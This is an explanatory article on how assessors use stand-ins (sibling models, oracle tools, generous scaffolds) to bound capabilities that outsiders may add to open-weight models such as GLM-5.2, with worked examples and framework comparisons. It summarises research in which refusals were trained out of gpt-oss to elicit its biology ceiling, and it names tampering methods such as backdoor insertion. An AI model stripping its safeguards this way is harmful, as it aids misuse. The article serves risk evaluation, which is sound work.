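# Upper-bound proxies: testing stand-ins for capabilities that others may add to released AI models

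## Retrofits of open-weight models, and why assessors test something else in their place

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. One example is GLM-5.2, a text-only model that the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. In July Baseten, a company that hosts models for other firms, gave it image input. Baseten's *GLM 5.2 With Vision* describes how its engineers took the image encoder from Kimi K2.6, a model by another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, and trained a small component to connect it to GLM-5.2. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot took part, according to *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, Baseten's public download page for the result.

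A retrofit is an ability that others add to a model after its release. Assessors, who may work inside or outside the developer, must judge before release whether a model could help someone do serious harm, but they cannot test a retrofit that does not exist yet. Instead, they can test another system or set-up that already has the missing ability or imitates it, hoping that it scores at least as high as any real retrofit will. Such a stand-in is also called an upper-bound proxy. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used that phrase for a version of the closed model o3 without its refusals, which stood in for whatever an attacker might get out of closed models with clever prompts.

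### Open weights and irreversible release

Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model responds to its input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones in the strict sense, because many developers publish weights but keep back the training data or part of the code. Someone would need those missing pieces to rebuild GLM-5.2 from scratch, but not to extend it. Z.ai released the model under the MIT licence, which permits modification and redistribution, as The Decoder reported in *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*.

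A company that serves a closed model can change its safety filters, cut off an account, watch for abuse or shut the model down. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer loses all these options once users have downloaded the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can withdraw every copy or make sure that every copy receives a safety update.

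A developer that keeps a model on its own servers decides when the model gains a new ability, and can test it again first. Z.ai could do this with GLM-5.4, which has image understanding and which Z.ai offered through its own subscription service in November 2026, as TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported. Baseten decided when GLM-5.2 gained a new ability, and only tests run before June could affect Z.ai's decision to publish that model.

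### What others can add

To accept images, a language model needs an encoder, a smaller network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and an adapter trained to convert those lists into the form in which the model receives words. Rescaling the signals that mark each word's position, usually with some further training on long texts, lengthens the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). OpenAI used one published method, YaRN, to extend the context window of its own open-weight models to 131,072 tokens, or word fragments, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Tool use requires a description of each tool in the model's prompt and a program that carries out the model's calls and returns the results. A scaffold, or harness, is the larger program around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop so that it can act repeatedly.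 Further training changes the weights themselves by showing the model new examples or rewarding answers of a chosen kind.

Some of these additions improve an ability that the released model already has. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to search the web and run Python code, and supplied basic harnesses for both, so an assessor can measure these abilities before an outsider builds a better scaffold. Other additions supply an ability that the model lacks, such as image input for GLM-5.2.

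One release can also lead to several versions of the same retrofit. GLM-5.2 has at least two other image retrofits besides Baseten's. *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* uses the encoder from Google's Gemma 4. *GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)* uses Moonshot's encoder on a reduced copy of GLM-5.2 that keeps 32 of the original 256 "experts" (subnetworks, only a few of which the model uses at a time). It takes up about 194 gigabytes, and its developers trained it mainly for screenshots and app interfaces. Hugging Face, the site where developers share most open models, lists 117 compressed versions of GLM-5.2, most of them unrelated to images.

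### Why a test of the released model gives only a lower bound

Suppose a released model scores 40 out of 100 on a set of biology questions. Anyone can use the model as it is, so people will have access to at least that much ability. The score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model and its later variants can do.

Test scores fall short of a model's ceiling partly because of weak testing. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a plain prompt seldom brings out a model's best work. Elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get a model to show the most it can do, can raise a score greatly. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b scored 0.0 on one set of long-form questions about biological risk because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and made it better at biology, it scored above the human expert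 baseline.

The remaining capabilities are ones the model lacks entirely. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 could not read a photograph, whatever the prompt, unless someone added a component to process images. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a model passes its evaluation, outsiders produce derivatives that would have failed it, and no mechanism exists for testing the derivatives before people use them.

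The fullest guidance on this point is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. It tells developers to reason about "a distribution of possible downstream model variants" rather than assess a single deployed system. It also tells them to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, meaning the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from them.

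Tse and colleagues sort those outsiders into four tiers:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain a model fully and engineer agents around it
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise match a developer's.

They put more weight on how the tiers interact than on any single tier, since a professional team can modify a model and republish it, and ordinary users then only have to download it. Baseten's retrofit followed the same route for a harmless purpose. Its full version takes up about 757 gigabytes and needs eight high-end processors, which rules out most home users, but the reduced copy described above suggests how quickly others work to lower these requirements.

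Tse and colleagues say that ordinary input-output evaluations can indicate only the lower bound of worst-case behaviour, while simulated tampering, in which the assessor plays the attacker and modifies the model, provides "tighter upper bounds". But a simulated attack shows only that some score is achievable, and an attacker with more money or better ideas may reach a higher one. The result is an upper bound only if the assessor's attack is at least as good as anyone else's. Otherwise it is a better lower bound, which is still useful.

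The interventions they want simulated include fine-tuning, pruning, distillation, model merging and backdoor insertion, but not an added image encoder or an extended context window. They do call for new tests after a material change in a model's architecture or tool use, but they address that call to developers, so it doesn't cover an outside company that adds vision.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a 2026 publication from the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and checked whether 37 model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026 met them. Most families met none of the four, and one met all of them.

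### What assessors test instead

The most direct approach is to build the retrofit and test it. Wallace and colleagues did this by further training gpt-oss with web browsing and a computer terminal, assuming an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. GLM-5.2 would also have been a good candidate, because Kimi K2.6 was already available when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and the connecting component that Baseten trained was tiny compared with the language model. Where the parts exist and are cheap to join, an assessor who prefers a stand-in should explain why.

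Often there is a good reason. A single build is one variant out of many, and the people who later attempt the same thing may be better at it than the assessor was. Some of the parts do not exist yet, such as next year's image encoder. Four kinds of stand-in are meant to cover that ground:

- A sibling model is a related model, usually from the same developer, that already has the ability the released model lacks. It replaces a retrofit that adds a new kind of input or a longer context window.
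- An oracle tool always returns the right result, for example a perfect written description of an image, or exactly the passage on which a question turns. It replaces the encoder, search engine or retrieval system that others may attach.
- A generous scaffold gives the released model more tools, attempts and computing time than most users would. It replaces agent software that others have yet to write.
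- Expert help puts specialists beside the model to guide it and correct its mistakes. It replaces skill that better prompts, software or training may later supply.

The argument for testing a sibling is that an ability present from early in training should be stronger than one added afterwards. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model, offers some support. It reports that mixing images into training from the start tended to give better results than adding them late, for the same total amount of data. But a suitable sibling may not exist when the assessor needs one. The first GLM-5 model with built-in image input was GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Cloudflare's *glm-5.3-flash (Zhipu AI)*, and it came after GLM-5.2.

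Assessors can also use an existing product as the stand-in. To estimate how much a browsing tool would add to an open model, Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search service that appears to run on the open-weight model DeepSeek R1, so they didn't have to build a browsing version of R1.

A proxy task is a harmless task, such as finding the error in an ordinary laboratory protocol, that assessors use in place of a dangerous one. It is different from a stand-in, though many tests use both, and either substitution can go wrong even if the other is sound.

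### The threshold decision

Assessors mostly want stand-ins for deciding whether a model could reach a capability threshold. Many developers have published safety policies that define such thresholds and commit the company to particular safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for instance, is the point at which a model gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. For an open-weight model, the assessor wants to be able to say that no plausible retrofit would take it past a given threshold.

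Write s(M) for the score of the released model, s(R) for the score of a retrofit R, and s(P) for the score of the stand-in. The unmodified model counts as one of its own variants, so its score can never exceed the highest score in the set. If the stand-in does its job, then

s(M) ≤ max s(R) ≤ s(P)

where the maximum runs over every plausible retrofit. The left-hand inequality holds automatically, at least when the assessor has measured all the scores well. The right-hand one is an assumption, known as dominance, and it needs a separate argument for each stand-in.

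If the threshold X is 60 (all numbers here are invented), a released model that scores 65 has already crossed it, and no stand-in is needed. If the model scores 40 and the stand-in scores 55, the assessor can claim that retrofits will stay below the threshold, provided that dominance holds, meaning that no retrofit would outscore the stand-in. If the stand-in scores 90, the question stays open, because 90 may be a loose bound, far above what any real retrofit would reach. The worst outcome is false reassurance, where the stand-in scores 55, the developer publishes the weights, and a retrofit later scores 65.

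Real thresholds are harder to place on a scale than 60 out of 100, because policies define them in words and test scores only indicate whether a model has reached them. This matters a little less for upper bounds than one might expect. Wallace and colleagues say that a good result on their cybersecurity tests would not prove that a model had reached "High", but a poor one strongly indicates that the model lacks necessary skills.

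The word "plausible" also needs a definition, because the maximum depends on who is trying. Zhang argues that assessors should write down their assumed adversary before testing, and proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Time horizon is particularly important for retrofits. An assessor looking six months ahead can work mostly with parts already on the market, but one looking three years ahead should also account for likely improvements in encoders, scaffolds and training methods.

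The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework uses risk thresholds to decide how a developer may release a model. A model belongs in the green zone, which allows full publication of the weights, only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and its potential modifications. The yellow zone calls for staged or restricted access, and in the red zone the developer suspends release. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, in which vetted security partners examined the model first and Z.ai published the weights once the safety evaluations were complete.

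Some researchers doubt that anyone can support a claim of this kind. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month Anthropic, writing about a closed model that it could still monitor and withdraw, conceded that ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. Testing a stand-in does not remove this objection, but it makes the safety claim depend on the stated premise that no plausible retrofit will beat this particular system on this particular task. Other people can then examine and challenge that premise.

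Assessors can also ask the narrower question of how much a release would add to what people can already obtain. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement on this "marginal" approach, and OpenAI gave it more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases. Tse and colleagues also accept it but warn that small increases can add up over successive releases. The marginal approach does not avoid the problem of retrofits, however, because people could also retrofit the existing models in ways not yet tried. Wallace and colleagues further trained gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst case for those rivals.

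## Deciding whether a stand-in can bound a retrofit at all

Dominance is always relative to a particular task. For example, a stand-in can outscore every retrofit at describing photographs but score below one of them at drawing conclusions from what the photographs show.

Write T for the task and M + r for the released model M after someone has added the retrofit r. A stand-in P then bounds the risk on T if

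s(P, T) ≥ max s(M + r, T)

where the maximum runs over R, the set of plausible retrofits. Enlarging R can only raise the right-hand side, so a claim that covers a longer period or more capable actors needs a fresh argument.

Since assessors usually cannot measure the right-hand side before release, they have to argue for the inequality from what they know about the parts.

### The four things to argue

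An assessor who claims dominance has to show that:

1. P is at least as good as any plausible retrofit on each skill that the task needs
2. P is at least as good when the task calls for those skills together
3. the testers have fully elicited P, because a measured score is only a lower bound on P's own ability
4. T resembles the dangerous task closely enough for the result to carry over.

To compare skills, the assessor first lists what the task needs. Tse and colleagues recommend particular attention to "bottleneck capabilities", the ones whose presence or absence most directly decides whether someone can cause the harm. The stand-in doesn't need to lead on every skill, since a large lead on one can make up for a deficit on another. But then the claim depends on the size of both gaps, and the assessor can only estimate how good a future retrofit will be.

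Separate tests of each skill can fail to measure the ability to combine them, such as remembering a figure from a chart during a long calculation. Where possible, the assessor should test P on the whole task as well as on its parts.

Weak elicitation is a bigger problem for a stand-in than for the released model. Prompting M poorly gives a lower bound that still holds but is lower than it need be, whereas prompting P poorly gives a ceiling that is too low. Suppose a sibling model could score 0.55 with good prompting but scores 0.38 because it refuses some questions, and a retrofit later scores 0.42. The reported ceiling was too low even though the sibling was the better system. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its own models with the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, the best scaffolds then available, and fine-tuning if it plans to release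 the weights. A stand-in needs the same effort. Small shortfalls also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95 per cent of the time completes all ten about 60 per cent of the time, while one at 90 per cent does so only about 35 per cent of the time.

The last item on the list concerns proxy tasks. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a proxy task as one that resembles the dangerous task or includes easier components of it. Easier components help the assessor because a system that fails them is unlikely to manage the whole task. A proxy that requires a different mix of skills is more of a problem, because it can change which system performs better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests of gpt-oss were harmless proxies for key steps.

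### A worked example

Suppose a task requires a model to read an image correctly and then reason correctly about it. In this invented example, a sibling model reads 80 per cent of the images correctly and reasons correctly 40 per cent of the time. The released model cannot see images, but it reasons correctly 70 per cent of the time, and with an adapter it would read 60 per cent of the images correctly. If success at reading an image is unrelated to success at reasoning about it, the assessor can multiply the two rates, which gives a success rate on the task of 32 per cent for the sibling and 42 per cent for the released model with the adapter.

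| Set-up | Reads | Reasons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Released model with an adapter | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Released model with perfect image descriptions | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The sibling does not bound the retrofit, although it is clearly better at the ability that the retrofit adds. An assessor who compared only image reading would have seen that the sibling scored 0.8 and the retrofit 0.6, and concluded that the sibling dominates. If the threshold were 0.40, the sibling's 0.32 would be falsely reassuring.

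The sibling is an upper bound only for adapters that read no more than about 46 per cent of the images (0.32 / 0.7). An assessor could try to defend that limit, but better encoders would soon exceed it. The sibling would also have bounded the adapter in the table if it had reasoned correctly at least 52.5 per cent of the time. The assessor can compare a sibling's reasoning with the released model's before release, using text alone.

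Perfect descriptions bound the retrofit because no adapter can read images better than perfectly. If next year's encoder read 90 per cent of the images, the score would be 0.63, still below 0.70.

### When the two skills are not independent

Multiplying the rates assumes that the images a model misreads are no harder to reason about than the others. But a cluttered photograph may be hard both to read and to reason about, so that the model succeeds at both on the same easy questions. If the two kinds of success overlap as much as possible, the adapter's score equals the smaller of the two rates, 0.6. If the model instead misreads as many as possible of the images it could have reasoned about, the score is 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3.

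The same calculation for the sibling gives a range from 0.2 to 0.4. The two ranges overlap, so separate scores for reading and reasoning are not enough to determine whether the sibling bounds the retrofit.

With perfect descriptions, the score is 0.70 whatever the pattern, because only the reasoning can go wrong. The skills may also help each other, since a model that reasons well might detect that its reading of a gauge is impossible and re-examine the image. It would then read more images correctly inside the task than in a separate reading test. But the score still cannot exceed 0.70 unless the retrofit also improves the reasoning. If the adapter's training included many worked problems and raised the reasoning rate to 0.8, the score with an encoder that read 90 per cent of the images correctly would be 0.72. The bound would also fail if the images held details that the descriptions left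 out.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of how much danger the safeguards in open models conceal, multiplies rates in this way for the Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 families. Its score is a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions times its ability on harmless ones, which is accurate only if willingness and ability are unrelated. Someone who wants an upper bound for an open-weight model can set willingness to 1, since outsiders can remove the refusals. The paper notes that its score will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. That error is safe for an upper bound, but a score that is too low is not, and this could happen if someone trains a model specifically on the dangerous subject.

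### Stacked retrofits

People can combine retrofits, so R has to include the combinations. For example, Baseten published its image version of GLM-5.2 for download, and anyone can fine-tune that version or put it into a scaffold.

In the same invented task, with a threshold of 0.75, the released model scores 0.70 when given perfect descriptions. A separate test shows that further training would raise its reasoning rate from 0.7 to 0.9, which gives a score of 0.54 with the 60 per cent adapter. Both scores are below the threshold, but someone who combines the further training with an encoder that reads 90 per cent of the images will score 0.81. To cover that combination, the assessor has to give perfect descriptions to the further-trained model, which scores 0.90.

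Adding up gains that the assessor measured separately does not solve the problem. Without an adapter, the released model scores zero on this task even after further training, so the training appears to add nothing. The adapter alone adds 0.42, but the adapter and the training together give 0.54.

A scaffold can have a similar effect. If it let the model look at each image three times, and the model could tell when it had read one correctly, the 60 per cent adapter would read about 94 per cent of the images. The score would rise from 0.42 to about 0.66, more than the better encoder achieves by itself. (This assumes that the three attempts are independent, which is generous.)

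Five retrofits give 31 combinations. If adding a retrofit never lowers the score, the combination of all five is the strongest, and a stand-in that scores at least as high also bounds the other 30. But retrofits can interfere with one another. Training a model on images might weaken its coding, so the best combination for a coding task might leave out the image training. An assessor who suspects interference should also run the stand-in with individual parts switched off.

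Information can also be part of a stack. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of training data one of the most durable defences for open weights, but they note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied through retrieval or tools. Such a model might do badly with a better scaffold alone, because it lacks the knowledge, and badly with document search alone, because it cannot plan around what it finds, but do well with both.

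### Loose bounds and saturated tests

With a threshold of 0.60, the score of 0.70 with perfect descriptions is too loose a bound to show whether the adapter would stay below the threshold. The adapter actually scores 0.42, well below it, but the assessor doesn't know that.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on frontier AI, treats some evaluations as one-sided, meaning they can help rule out a threshold but cannot show that a model has reached it. It therefore makes sense to begin with the most generous stand-in that takes few resources to run. If even that scores below the threshold, the assessor can stop.

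If the model scores above the threshold when given accurate descriptions of the images, the assessor can tighten the bound by assuming a limit on how well an encoder reads images. Suppose the threshold is 0.60, the model scores 0.70, and the best encoder on the market reads 80 per cent of the images. The assessor could put errors into 20 per cent of the descriptions, which would lower the score to 0.56 and clear the model. That result would no longer hold if someone built an encoder that reads more than about 86 per cent of the images, because 0.86 × 0.70 is just over 0.60, but people can at least watch for such an encoder.

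When a stand-in covers several retrofits at once, its overestimates of each one compound. In the stacked example, the stand-in scored 0.90, while the further-trained model with the 60 per cent adapter scored 0.54. An assessor who allows for perfect vision, perfect search, unlimited attempts and expert help all together will often learn only that a model with all of these would succeed.

A test is saturated when the systems being compared score close to its maximum. Saturation can mislead an assessor who uses the test to argue for dominance. A high score for the stand-in can't by itself give false reassurance, because it isn't evidence that the released model lacks the capability. But suppose the sibling scores 0.96 and the released model 0.97 on an easy reasoning test. The assessor concludes that they reason equally well and uses the sibling as a stand-in on a harder task, where the sibling's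 real success rate is 0.4 and the released model's is 0.7. The remedy is to use harder questions until the scores spread out.

Tests can also be too hard. If P scores zero, the assessor should check that a human expert or a stronger system can pass, because a broken tool or a short time limit would also produce a zero.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Zhang describes, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. On a test of that size, luck in the choice of questions can also move a middling score by about five percentage points in either direction, so a two-point lead does not show that a stand-in is better.

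### Whether upper bounds exist for open weights

A Redwood Research post defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound. To bound misuse, the developer could replace the person who might misuse the model with a "bounding adversary", someone at least as dangerous. In practice this is a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it. Whether the replacement works depends on how the two compare in labour and skill. In the post's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the likely terrorists combined, and each member is probably more skilled.

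An open release makes that comparison much harder. Training and scaffolding methods might improve radically, and according to the post, probably no red team could stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The post suggests forecasting the improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can act on a bad result. For open weights, the assessor has to rely mainly on the forecast.

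The post also gives a reason to think that a red team can keep up with lone attackers. The team is weaker than the whole open-source community, but it can read the same published research as the attackers. For open weights, this holds only while the team keeps testing. If the assessors test once and then publish the weights, attackers benefit from later research that the test doesn't reflect.

OpenAI similarly says in its *Preparedness Framework* that it regards any one-time elicitation in its own tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. The blogger thezvi had made the same point about the 2023 version in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, arguing that nobody, however skilled, can draw out of a model everything that internet users will after release, so developers have to assume that others will go further and set their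 thresholds accordingly.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, argues that the whole point of an evaluation is to obtain an upper bound. It says an assessor can get one by adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would achieve. It objects that OpenAI had not mentioned one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that thresholds should include safety margins, since dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.

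OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats that a one-time test gives a lower bound, but adds that the company applies "appropriate safety margins" and has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased closed model, had reached its highest cybersecurity threshold. No estimate put Astra's ceiling below that threshold, even though OpenAI kept the model's weights. The company's wording may change again, since *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

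OpenAI and its critic, AI Lab Watch, disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI is describing a measured score, while AI Lab Watch is describing the figure an assessor reaches by adding an allowance to that score. The allowance is a forecast of other people's progress, so the bound is only as reliable as that forecast.

A footnote in the *Preparedness Framework* comes close to assuming dominance. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for models that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below its "High" threshold, unless it has reason to expect a significant gain in capability. The assumption is reasonable for a company that knows what it changed and can test the result, but it would be a poor one about outsiders, who often modify a model to make it more capable.

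An assessor can defend a narrower claim about named retrofits, by named actors, for a stated time. For example, the claim might be that no image adapter a small company could build from published encoders for less than $1 million before the end of 2027 will take M past 0.75 on T. Other people can check each part of that claim and, if it is wrong, identify which part failed.

Developers seldom name the actor so clearly. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve published safety policies and found none in those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia. The start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, have largely not made this kind of disclosure.

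Test results depend on which actor the test is meant to represent. Zhang asks whether a test should count a task as solved when a model succeeds in any of five attempts or in any of 100. If a single attempt succeeds 2 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent with five attempts and 87 per cent with 100. Five attempts might represent an attacker with a few weeks and $10,000, while 100 might represent a patient, well-funded group.

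Redwood Research's doubt applies more to some stand-ins than to others. Testing with a sibling model, a generous scaffold or expert help assumes that the assessor's effort, or the original developer's, exceeds what outsiders will manage later. Perfect image descriptions require no such assumption about vision, because no outsider can read an image better than perfectly. The assumption is still needed for the example's other factor, the 70 per cent reasoning rate, which further training or better prompts may raise. A time limit on the claim therefore mainly reflects how far the assessor trusts that figure.

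According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, when OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. If the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, the company can test it again when one of these conditions arises. Open weights stay public after the period a safety claim covers, so the assessor also has to consider what happens then. Tse and colleagues make the acceptable level of risk depend partly on how well society can withstand the harm at the time of release. A claim that holds for two years may be enough if DNA suppliers will have to screen every order for dangerous sequences by then, but if nobody is building such defences, the problem is only postponed.

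## Using a multimodal sibling to stand in for added vision

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.2, an assessor could have tested a multimodal model as a stand-in for the vision that Baseten later added. This choice assumes that training on images early works better than adding vision later, and controlled experiments on small models mostly support that assumption. But outsiders have now added vision to several large models, and some multimodal siblings score no higher than those modified models.

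### How outsiders add vision

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In GLM-5.2, each embedding has 6,144 numbers. The encoder that Baseten took from Kimi K2.6 divides a picture into small patches and produces 1,152 numbers for each one. The adapter, or projector, converts the numbers for four neighbouring patches into one list of 6,144, which GLM-5.2 can process as if it were a word. Baseten allows up to 4,096 of these image tokens per picture.

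Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, describe the combined system with a formula, which in simplified notation is

p(answer | image, question) = f(A(E(image)), question)

Here E is the encoder, A is the adapter and f is the language model, which receives the converted image followed by the question. Lee and colleagues at Baseten froze E and f and trained only A, which has about 50 million parameters, compared with 743 billion in GLM-5.2. The model therefore answers questions without images as well as it did before.

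They built the adapter in three steps:

1. They took Kimi's own adapter and fitted a linear conversion from Kimi's embeddings to GLM-5.2's, using the tokens that both models share. This takes minutes on one processor and gives the adapter a rough starting point.
2. They trained it on 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, wrote the questions and answers. The answers contained no reasoning, so the adapter learned to make GLM-5.2 reply at once instead of thinking first.
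3. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on 16,384 competition maths problems shown only as pictures. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for reasoning in the proper format, and this brought the reasoning back.

Baseten's first version, from July, had a random starting point and used 66,000 images. The training error stayed high for about 900 steps, long enough for an engineer to conclude wrongly that the method did not work, and then dropped sharply. Baseten attributes the drop to the adapter finally matching image features to GLM-5.2's embeddings.

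Lee and colleagues also examined where recognition happens in the system. A simple classifier given only the adapter's output could separate an object from its background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GLM-5.2's 78 layers added at most 0.03 to that score. This suggests that the encoder and adapter largely determine what the system recognizes, and the language model supplies the reasoning.

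Some retrofits also train the language model, either by updating every parameter or by using LoRA, a lighter method that freezes the existing weights and trains small additions to them.

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the adapter method late fusion and reserves the word "native" for two other designs. In mid-fusion, an encoder feeds a language model that also trains on images. In early fusion, a single network handles every kind of input without a separate frozen encoder. The label can mislead an assessor looking for a sibling, because the paper counts InternVL3.5 as native although its developers started from finished text models. It is more useful to ask when a model was first trained on images and how many it was trained on.

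### Whether early training on images helps

Researchers have tested whether a model needs a separate vision encoder and when it should start learning from images. Of these two choices, only the timing distinguishes a natively multimodal sibling from a text model with vision added later.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models with up to 4 billion active parameters, mainly to study the vision encoder. When they trained everything from scratch, models with and without an encoder did about equally well, and the smallest ones did slightly better without. They also compared a model trained on images from the start with one that began as a finished text model. The retrofitted model was ahead at first. The native model caught up on image captions within 100 billion tokens, but needed up to a trillion on text and on documents that mix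 text with pictures. This is weak support for using a multimodal sibling as an upper bound, since the native model caught up but did not clearly do better.

Researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford report a larger effect in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026). They trained each model on one trillion tokens, starting with a text-only phase that ranged from zero to 800 billion tokens. Half of the remaining data was visual. Models with a longer text-only phase did worse on most visual tests. But the model with the longest text-only phase was trained on only about 100 billion visual tokens, compared with 500 billion for the model that had images from the start, so some of the decline must come from having less visual data.

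In another experiment, the same researchers gave every model an identical 200 billion tokens of mixed training after text-only phases of different lengths. The models with the longest text-only phases used their vision parameters less. Their layers reserved for images produced weaker signals, both in training and in use, and the models paid less attention to the image when answering. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and suggest that a strong language model learns to guess from the text instead of using the image. These are measurements of the models' internals, not their test scores.

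In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) withheld images for the first 25 to 75 per cent of training while keeping the total number of image examples the same. Scores on visual questions still clearly fell, so the delay itself hurts performance.

Brown and colleagues also dispute Shukor and colleagues' result on encoders. In one comparison, a model with an encoder averaged 44.4 per cent on visual questions, against 39.0 per cent for a model without one. They think Shukor and colleagues may have trained their encoder too slowly and obscured the difference by averaging text results with image results. If Brown and colleagues are right, a sibling without an encoder may read images worse than a retrofit that has one, even though the sibling is natively multimodal.

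In an experiment that resembles a retrofit, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text and then continued training it with images. An encoder pretrained separately did worse than a new one trained alongside the language model, mostly on reading text, charts and fine visual detail. People who add vision to a released model usually borrow an encoder, so their models probably lose performance in a similar way.

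These experiments compare models of the same size with similar training budgets, which an assessor can rarely do. The released model may be much larger than the sibling, or a generation newer, and either difference can outweigh the disadvantage of adding vision late. The Meta and Oxford researchers found that adding more text while keeping the amount of image data fixed improved the models on every category of visual question. Adding image data slightly lowered the models' language scores, so a native sibling may reason a little worse than a text model of the same size.

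### What the GLM retrofits can do

The usual tests are MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images in 30 subjects, and MMMU-Pro, a harder version. Random guessing scores 26 per cent on MMMU and 12 per cent on MMMU-Pro.

In July Baseten reported that GLM-5.2 with vision scored 55 per cent on MMMU-Pro, level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Lee and colleagues later measured 56.8 per cent on MMMU-Pro and 71.4 per cent on MMMU. When they used the same recipe on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, it scored 62.9 per cent on MMMU-Pro.

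Much of this score doesn't depend on the images. When Lee and colleagues withheld them, GLM-5.2 still got 42.3 per cent on MMMU-Pro and 63.6 on MMMU, so the images added 14.5 and 7.8 points. They helped most when they held data that the question did not repeat. In accounting, for example, the score rose from 36.7 to 56.7 with the images, while in art it fell from 63.3 to 56.7.

Earlier systems of this kind did far worse. BLIP-2 scored 34.0 per cent on MMMU and MiniGPT-4 scored 27.6. Lee and colleagues found that the size of the language model matters more than the size of the adapter, which researchers had blamed for these low scores. With the same encoder and a similar adapter, MMMU-Pro scores rose from 31.9 for a 4-billion-parameter model to 45.3 for a 14-billion one, levelled off at 32 billion, then rose about 12 points for the largest models. The largest models were trained with slightly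 different settings, so size may not explain all of that last increase.

One of those largest models, Nemotron-3-Ultra, scored 56.9 with an adapter, almost exactly the same as GLM-5.2. Lee and colleagues infer that the limit lies in the test and not in the language model. That is hard to believe, because Kimi K2.6 has the same encoder as the retrofits and NVIDIA lists its score on the same test as 79.4 per cent. The limit more likely lies in the adapter or its training, so someone else could do better.

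Comparing several images was the ability that did not emerge. Lee and colleagues tested it with BLINK, a benchmark of basic visual skills. On the eight tasks that involve more than one image, GLM-5.2 scored 39.6 per cent with the images and 37.8 without them, while guessing gives 37.1. The adapter had been trained only on single images. However, the scoring program could not parse 44.5 per cent of the answers and replaced them with random guesses. Nemotron-3-Ultra did better, scoring 46.9 per cent with images and 38.1 without.

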